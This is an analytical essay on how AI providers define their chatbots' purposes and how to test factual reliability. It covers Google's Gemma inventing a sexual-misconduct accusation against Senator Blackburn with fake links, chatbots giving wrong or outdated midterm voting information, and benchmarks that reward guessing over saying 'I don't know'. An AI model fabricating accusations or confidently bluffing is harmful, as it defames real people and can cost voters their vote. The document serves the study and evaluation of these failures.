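Under the AI Act's definition, much depends on what providers say about their systems, and they say quite different things in different documents. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic intends Claude to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. It sets high standards of honesty for Claude's sincere assertions, but Claude may write falsehoods in a role-play or persuasive essay that a user has asked for. Anthropic calls such statements "performative assertions", and the blogger thezvi gives playing devil's advocate as another example in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*.

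So Anthropic writes its rules as though Claude can assert things. Someone who denies this could still follow the rule by reading it to mean that Claude's text should match what Claude represents as true, unless the context makes clear that the text is fiction or advocacy. On either reading, a chatbot that meets Anthropic's standard would bluff less and admit more of its uncertainty, but it could still give an honest answer about the rice that is wrong, as Priya's was.

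OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. One of its headings is "Seek the truth together", and OpenAI lists factual accuracy among its basic standards of competence. The Spec also has rules against lying and factual errors, though users may override both, presumably so that they can play bluffing games. The Spec comes closer than Anthropic's honesty rules to what a person with a factual question wants, because a model that sincerely gives a wrong answer still falls short of the Spec.

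If developers reward a model for following these documents, the documents also influence what it learns, which helps give its outputs the descriptive function that Butlin and Viebahn require for assertion. It would be odd for a company that trains a model to get facts right to argue that accuracy was never part of the model's purpose.

OpenAI's terms of use, by contrast, warn that output may be inaccurate and tell users not to treat it as their sole source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice. Anthropic's consumer terms likewise tell users not to rely on outputs without independently confirming them.

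OpenAI's advertising is more inviting. When the company added search to ChatGPT in October 2024, it promised fast, timely answers with links to sources. At the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using the model to talking with a PhD-level expert on any topic. Such a remark would probably count as a promotional statement under the AI Act.

One can reconcile the terms with the advertising, since a sensible person may get a second opinion on an expert's advice, and OpenAI's warning against a *sole* source suggests that ChatGPT is one source among others. But few people who ask an expert about leftovers expect to need a second opinion before eating them. The Munich court rejected a similar defence from Google for much the same reason.

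### Google's withdrawal of Gemma

In 2025, Google went further and said that Gemma, a family of small models, was not meant for factual questions at all. Anyone can download Gemma's weights and build them into other software. People could also try it in AI Studio, Google's website for developers.

On 30 October 2025, the US senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to Google's chief executive about Gemma's answer to the question "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?" According to Blackburn (2025), the answer was an invented story about sexual misconduct with a state trooper during a 1987 campaign, with links to supposed news articles. The campaign took place in 1998, there was no such accusation or trooper, and the links led to error pages or unrelated articles.

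Google responded by removing Gemma from AI Studio, though developers could still access it from their own programs. The company had seen reports of non-developers asking it factual questions. "We never intended this to be a consumer tool or model", it wrote in a statement reproduced in Senator Marsha Blackburn's *ICYMI in TechCrunch* (2025). TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model* quotes Google as saying that AI Studio requires users to attest that they are developers. A week after Blackburn's letter, Google vice-president Karan Bhatia told her that small open models like Gemma "are not designed to be factual assistants", Axios' *Google responds to Sen. Blackburn in AI "hallucination" clash* (2025) reports. Bhatia wrote that they were tools for developers to customise, and that problems arose when consumers used them and entered a misleading premise.

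Google's documentation only partly supports this. Blackburn's letter does not name the version of Gemma, but Google had released Gemma 3 earlier that year. The model card for its largest version, Google's *gemma-3-27b-it-qat-q4_0-gguf*, describes the Gemma 3 models as well suited to "question answering, summarization, and reasoning". Its list of intended uses includes chatbots, virtual assistants and answering researchers' questions about specific topics. The card for a related model, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3n* (2025), has almost the same list.

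Google had also tested Gemma 3 on factual questions. Before post-training, the largest version scored 85.5% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and the smallest scored 39.8%. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google's search engine, they scored 36.1% and 9.5%. These scores suggest that nobody should rely on Gemma's memory for facts, and the card warns that the models "are not knowledge bases" and may produce incorrect or outdated statements. But warning that a model often gets facts wrong does not amount to saying that factual questions are outside its purpose.

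Google's defence confuses who may use Gemma with what they may use it for. The attestation in AI Studio limits use to developers but doesn't limit the questions they can ask, and a developer who builds a customer-service chatbot on Gemma needs correct answers as much as any consumer does. Google could reply that developers are supposed to tune the model or supply it with documents first, as Bhatia's letter suggests. The card could have stated this plainly, as Google DeepMind's *FunctionGemma model card* does for another small model, which it describes at the outset as "not intended for use as a direct dialogue model".

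The complaint about a misleading premise is weaker still, because the question about Blackburn doesn't presuppose that anyone had accused her. "No" would have been a good answer, and a person who had heard a rumour and wanted to check it would ask the same way.

In *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), Senator Marsha Blackburn objects that people had downloaded Gemma more than 200 million times, so removing it from one website did nothing about the copies in other products. She calls the distinction between consumer products and developer models an admission that Google released a model without safeguards it knew how to build. Her evidence is that Gemini, Google's main chatbot, did not invent accusations when asked the same question.

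She is right about the copies, but the withdrawal did stop people without programming skills from asking Gemma questions on Google's own site. The comparison with Gemini shows that Google can build a system that avoids this particular falsehood, but not that a model small enough to run on a laptop could avoid such falsehoods in general. Her demand that Google shut its models down until it can control them would also take Gemma away from developers who use it for translation or sorting documents.

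In April 2026 Google released Gemma 4 and invited people to try the larger versions in AI Studio, so the withdrawal did not last for the whole Gemma family. The Next Web (2026) also reports that the models were available in AI Studio from the start. Google's *Gemma 4* promotes the models' reasoning and their use in agents, and contains no warning about factual questions.

### When a stated limit should count

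A provider needs to be able to limit what its product is for. Nobody can test a general model on every question people might ask it. If the purpose included every foreseeable question, a university that wanted to release a small experimental model would first have to make it reliable on medicine and law. Limits also give people useful information. A manufacturer that labels a washing line "not for climbing" has told climbers what they need to know, and it shouldn't have to make the line strong enough to hold a person.

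A provider, though, designs the product and profits from how people use it. A hotel that puts a diving board over a shallow pool can't excuse itself with a "No diving" sign. The sign is true and useful, but guests will dive because the hotel built the board. Similarly, a chatbot that answers any question in confident prose leads people to rely on its answers, and small print under the text box does little to change that.

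The label on the washing line is more convincing than the hotel's sign partly because the manufacturer loses sales to climbers by printing it. A general warning that a chatbot can make mistakes loses its provider almost no customers, since people go on asking the chatbot about rice. By this standard, Google's statement that FunctionGemma is not for direct dialogue is a real limit, because Google gave up a use before anything had gone wrong. Google also gave up a use when it removed Gemma from AI Studio, which counts in its favour, although it did so only after a senator complained.

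A provider can also build the limit into the product. A chatbot for creative writing could decline to say whether food is safe and refer the user to a food safety agency. The invited use would then match the declared purpose, but users would lose answers that might mostly have been correct, and some users have nobody else to ask late at night. A provider may reasonably decide that its chatbot does more good by answering. It has then chosen to offer answers to factual questions, even if it tells users not to rely on them.

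## How to test whether a system is fit for factual use

When a provider offers a chatbot that answers factual questions, the provider and anyone else who can use it can test whether the answers are good enough, without first settling whether a chatbot makes assertions. If a voter asks what identification she needs and gets a wrong answer, poll workers may turn her away whether or not anyone asserted that answer.

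### From a purpose to a test

A tester can turn a purpose into a test in five steps:

1. Name the use, such as telling US voters how, when and where to vote.
2. Collect questions that people with this use really ask, in their own words.
3. Choose what to measure.
4. Decide how many errors are tolerable, given the harm that an error does.
5. Test the product as people meet it, with its usual instructions, search and warnings.

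"Answering factual questions" is too broad a use to sample, and even "helping with elections" covers several uses. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations with Claude from a single week. About 0.51% were about elections or voting, so a random sample of 1,000 conversations would have included about five of them.

People's questions also change with the date and the contest. By Election Day, more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people wanted information, such as how to register, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding on judicial races and ballot measures. A test of registration questions would miss voters whose only information about the judges on their ballot comes from the chatbot.

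The tolerable error rate depends on what happens to somebody who believes a wrong answer. Voting rules in the United States differ between states, counties and even precincts. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* warns that a voter who gets an answer for the wrong year or state can miss a deadline, submit an incomplete application or go to the wrong polling place. She can't vote the following week instead, so even one harmful answer in 100 may be too many, although the same rate would be excellent in a chatbot for pub quiz practice.

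A stricter limit on the error rate requires a longer test. A chatbot that gets 3% of its answers wrong has about a 5% chance of answering 100 randomly chosen questions without an error, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05. To rule out an error rate of 1% with the same confidence, a tester would need about 300 questions without an error.

The last step matters because a model and a product built on it can perform very differently. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprinted *New York Times* article, reports that Gemini 3 on its own gave incorrect information 28% of the time in Google's own analysis. Google's AI Overviews, which use the same model with search, were wrong about 9% of the time in a similar test. The article also reports that two identical searches, seconds apart, may produce one accurate overview and one inaccurate one, so asking each question more than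 once is worthwhile.

### Four things to measure

A system can do well on one measure of factual quality and badly on the others:

| Measure | What the tester checks | How a poor system could still do well |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How many of all the questions it answers correctly | It guesses whenever it doesn't know, and sounds certain every time |
| Calibration | Whether claims it makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time | It is right half the time and always gives its confidence as 50% |
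| Willingness to abstain | How often it declines when it would otherwise have been wrong | It declines nearly everything |
| Support by the cited source | Whether the linked page contains what the answer claims | It faithfully repeats a false page |

The last row describes a case from the 2026 midterms. A firm called Wedgewood Polls published election polls, which several well-known poll aggregators picked up. In October the firm admitted that it had made up the data. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports that the polls had appeared in AI answers about 15 races. An answer that quoted Wedgewood's fabricated numbers exactly would have been fully supported by its source.

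Marking the answers can also introduce mistakes. Many tests compare an answer with a list of acceptable ones, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a valid answer may be missing from the list. For example, "Bombay" would be marked wrong if the list contained only "Mumbai". Other tests use a second AI model as the marker. It can recognise that both names refer to the same city, but Kalai and colleagues note that it may also accept a wrong but convincing bluff.

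### The study of Google's AI Overviews

The start-up Oumi found that 91% of overviews were correct and that 56% of the correct answers lacked full support. Its study used SimpleQA, a set of just over 4,000 difficult factual questions that OpenAI compiled. A program entered each question as a Google search, then saved the overview and the passages it cited. GPT-5 judged whether the overview answered the question correctly, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, judged whether the cited passages supported each sentence.

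Oumi ran the test twice, before and after Google upgraded the model behind the overviews. Between the two tests, accuracy rose and support fell:

| | October 2025, Gemini 2 | February 2026, Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 91% |
| Share of correct overviews without full support | 37% | 56% |
| Correct and fully supported (calculated from the rows above) | about 54% | about 40% |

Oumi gives 39% for the last figure. The other 61% weren't necessarily false, because an overview counted as correct if its answer to the question was right, whereas full support required a source for every claim. An overview that gave the right year for a museum's opening but added an unsupported detail about the architect would be correct without being fully supported. The strict definition only partly explains the low figure, though, since the sources backed only 67% of individual claims.

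One overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened in 1986. According to the Miami Herald article, the overview cited three sources: a Facebook page that didn't mention the date, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about three percentage points of each other on SimpleQA and on a version that Google has checked. This addresses the errors but not the second objection, because Google's version consists of about a quarter of the original questions. SimpleQA is deliberately hard, so the overviews may be more accurate on everyday searches, but they may be less accurate on recent news, which a fixed set of questions can't cover. For example, when a man in Toronto asked Google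 when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, the overview said there were no credible reports of his death, directly above a newspaper headline about it.

Oumi also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it offers tools for building models like its judge. Its staff checked the judge by hand and found few mistakes, but the sample it describes contained only 25 accurate overviews. Oumi also couldn't see all the sources Google's model used, so some claims may have come from pages that the overview didn't cite. Those pages wouldn't help a user check the claims, though.

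### A scoring rule for "I don't know"

Suppose two chatbots can each answer 70 questions on a 100-question test without guessing. On the other 30, one says "I don't know", while the other guesses and gets 6 right. If only correct answers count, the chatbot that guesses wins by 76 to 70, despite giving 24 wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth could give some.

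They propose a rule with a threshold t, which the tester states in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If a model's chance of being right is c, then on average it can expect to score

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

by answering. Answering beats abstaining when this is greater than zero. Multiplying by 1 − t turns the condition into c(1 − t) > (1 − c)t, or c − ct > t − ct. Adding ct to both sides leaves c > t. A model that wants the highest score should therefore answer only when its confidence is above the threshold.

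At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) If a model is 80% confident, its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 60% confidence the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score.

If t is zero, a wrong answer costs nothing and the expected score is simply c. Any guess with some chance of being right then beats "I don't know". A higher threshold changes which of the two chatbots comes out ahead:

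| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Cautious chatbot | Bold chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 76 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 70 | 52 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 70 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 70 | −140 |

A tester can also set the confidence threshold for answering by the harm a wrong answer would do. If a wrong answer does k times as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold should be k/(k + 1). Suppose a right answer saves a voter ten minutes on her state's website, and a wrong one makes her lose her vote, which she thinks is 99 times as bad as saving ten minutes is good. She should want answers only when the chatbot's confidence is above 99%.

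Kalai and colleagues think it is impractical to base penalties on real harm, because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the user. That is a good reason not to do so in a general benchmark. But the harm varies much less when a tester has named a single use, and even a rough estimate of it can be enough to choose between a penalty of 3 and one of 99.

Stating the threshold also lets a tester ask a model the same questions at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. As the threshold rises, the model should answer fewer questions and get a larger share of its answers right. At 0.9, more than nine in ten of its answers should be correct. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. Testing for it shows whether a model acts on its uncertainty, which matters more to most users than whether it can express that uncertainty as a percentage.

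### Scores when wrong answers count against a model

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, already penalises wrong answers in its benchmark *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources, and its main score runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer cancels out a right one, and declining to answer neither adds nor subtracts points. This is Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 0.5.

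Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* reported in November 2025 that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon took first place with 13 points, mostly because it answered more questions correctly than the others. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of the 40 models tested had a positive score.

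Artificial Analysis reports that in a later ranking, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%. Even if it had answered every other question wrongly, it would have scored 57 − 43 = 14. But xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, so it measures how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

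A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. In another ranking from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model by current standards, had the lowest rate, at 1%. It presumably declined to answer nearly every question that was too hard for it. Such a model would give few false answers, but it might leave most questions unanswered.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. This lowered most scores even though the models hadn't changed, so scores on the two versions aren't comparable. Developers have also released stronger models since GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20. Across the 86 models in the new version, the average difference between scores on published and private questions was only 0.2 points, so there is little sign that models score well because they have memorised published answers.

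These scores measure how well models answer factual questions without looking anything up. They help developers choose a model, but they are a much weaker guide to the accuracy of a chatbot that looks up a state's voting rules before answering.

### Seven chatbots and the US midterms

A test before the 2026 midterms came closer to what voters would see. The research firm Dewey Digital ran it for the American nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The nonprofit and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describe more than 150,000 answers that ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode gave about 63 close races. The researchers took the questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. These are real questions, though people may word them differently when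 they talk to a chatbot.

In a sample from October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or got a stated fact wrong. The researchers separately counted the answers that could make somebody miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step, and these made up 5.9%. For the seven products together, that is almost six times the rate allowed by a standard of one harmful answer in 100.

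One in three of Claude's voting answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. If each product gave the same number of answers, the other four must have had an average error rate of about 7%. The overall rate of 13.9% is therefore a poor guide to any one product, and a voter would learn more from the rate for the chatbot she uses.

When the researchers asked voting questions in Spanish, 32% of the responses were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A voter who gets no answer still has to find the rules somewhere else, and only 15% of the official sources cited in the Spanish answers were in Spanish. A scoring rule that gives zero points for abstaining does not count this harm in either language.

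#### What counts as an error

Other tests of election answers in 2026 produced very different figures, partly because they counted different things. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, published *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* in September 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on Forum AI's study of four chatbots.

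| Test | What counted against an answer | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Innovating for the Public Good | Could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| Innovating for the Public Good | Wrong or outdated on a stated fact | 13.9% |
| ISD | Wrong or outdated | 12% |
| ISD | Wrong, outdated, unclear or incomplete | 29% |
| Forum AI | At least one factual error | nearly 36% |
| Forum AI | A failure of accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

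ISD and Innovating for the Public Good found nearly the same rate of wrong or outdated chatbot answers, but ISD treated all of them as potentially misleading, while Innovating for the Public Good treated fewer than half that way. In ISD's test, the model Muse Spark twice gave 4 November as Election Day. That error could make someone miss the vote, because the polls were open on the 3rd. Leaving out one of several accepted forms of identification is less likely to stop someone from voting. Forum AI's figure of 90% combines so many kinds of failure that it is little help in judging whether a voter would get to the right place on the right day.

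#### The developer interface

A tester who needs many thousands of answers can't type in every question by hand. A program can send the questions to a model through a developer interface, but the answers can differ from those on the model's website, as researchers who tested five models this way in 2024 said in the Las Vegas Sun.

The website may add search, instructions or safeguards that the interface leaves out. Testers can measure the effect by putting the same questions to both on the same days and comparing the error rates. Results from the interface are still useful because businesses build their own chatbots on it, and some voters may use a model through those chatbots without the safeguards in its maker's app.

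The date of the test also matters. EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) reported on 17 October that Claude would start answering questions about polling places and identification later that month. Some of Claude's answers in the October sample may therefore have come from a version that voters no longer used on Election Day. But people who wanted to register earlier in the autumn could only use the chatbot as it was then.

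### What an average says about one question

A chatbot's average error rate over thousands of questions may be a poor guide to its accuracy on the one question a voter asks. Suppose it wrongly answers 1% of 900 questions about election dates and 40% of 100 questions about identification. Its overall error rate is 49 in 1,000, or just under 5%, which overstates the risk of a wrong answer about dates and greatly understates the risk of one about identification.

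Testers can report results by topic, state and language, but the narrower the category, the fewer questions it contains. The test might include only three questions about identification in one Nevada county, and three answers show almost nothing. There is also no single correct way to divide the questions, which is the generality problem again. An average is still useful for choosing between products, or for deciding whether a company should offer one for this purpose at all.

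To judge the answer to her own question, the voter needs information that comes with it. Hedging in uncertain cases helps if testing has shown that the chatbot's hedged answers are more likely to be wrong. A link to an official page helps more because she can read the rule herself. But the States United Democracy Center found that, in nearly 1,000 answers from the autumn of 2025 and the following winter, AI platforms directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

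### Whether a warning makes the test unfair

Google prints "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses" under each overview. Providers might say it is unfair to test a product for reliability they never promised. That complaint would be reasonable if the product were a story-writing tool that tells users it can't answer questions about voting. If the tool declines such a question, a fair tester records an abstention, not an error.

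A general warning is different, because the product still answers. The warning may affect whether the provider is to blame for an error, but a wrong deadline is still wrong. Testers assessing whether a chatbot is fit for voters can't exclude the questions it gets wrong just because its provider expected some mistakes.

A provider can test the warning as part of the product. It could give one group the chatbot with the warning and another group the same chatbot without it, let both look up whatever they like, and then ask everyone when and where they would vote. If the first group caught most of the chatbot's errors by checking, the provider would have good evidence that the warning protects people. If both groups gave wrong answers equally often, it would have no such evidence.
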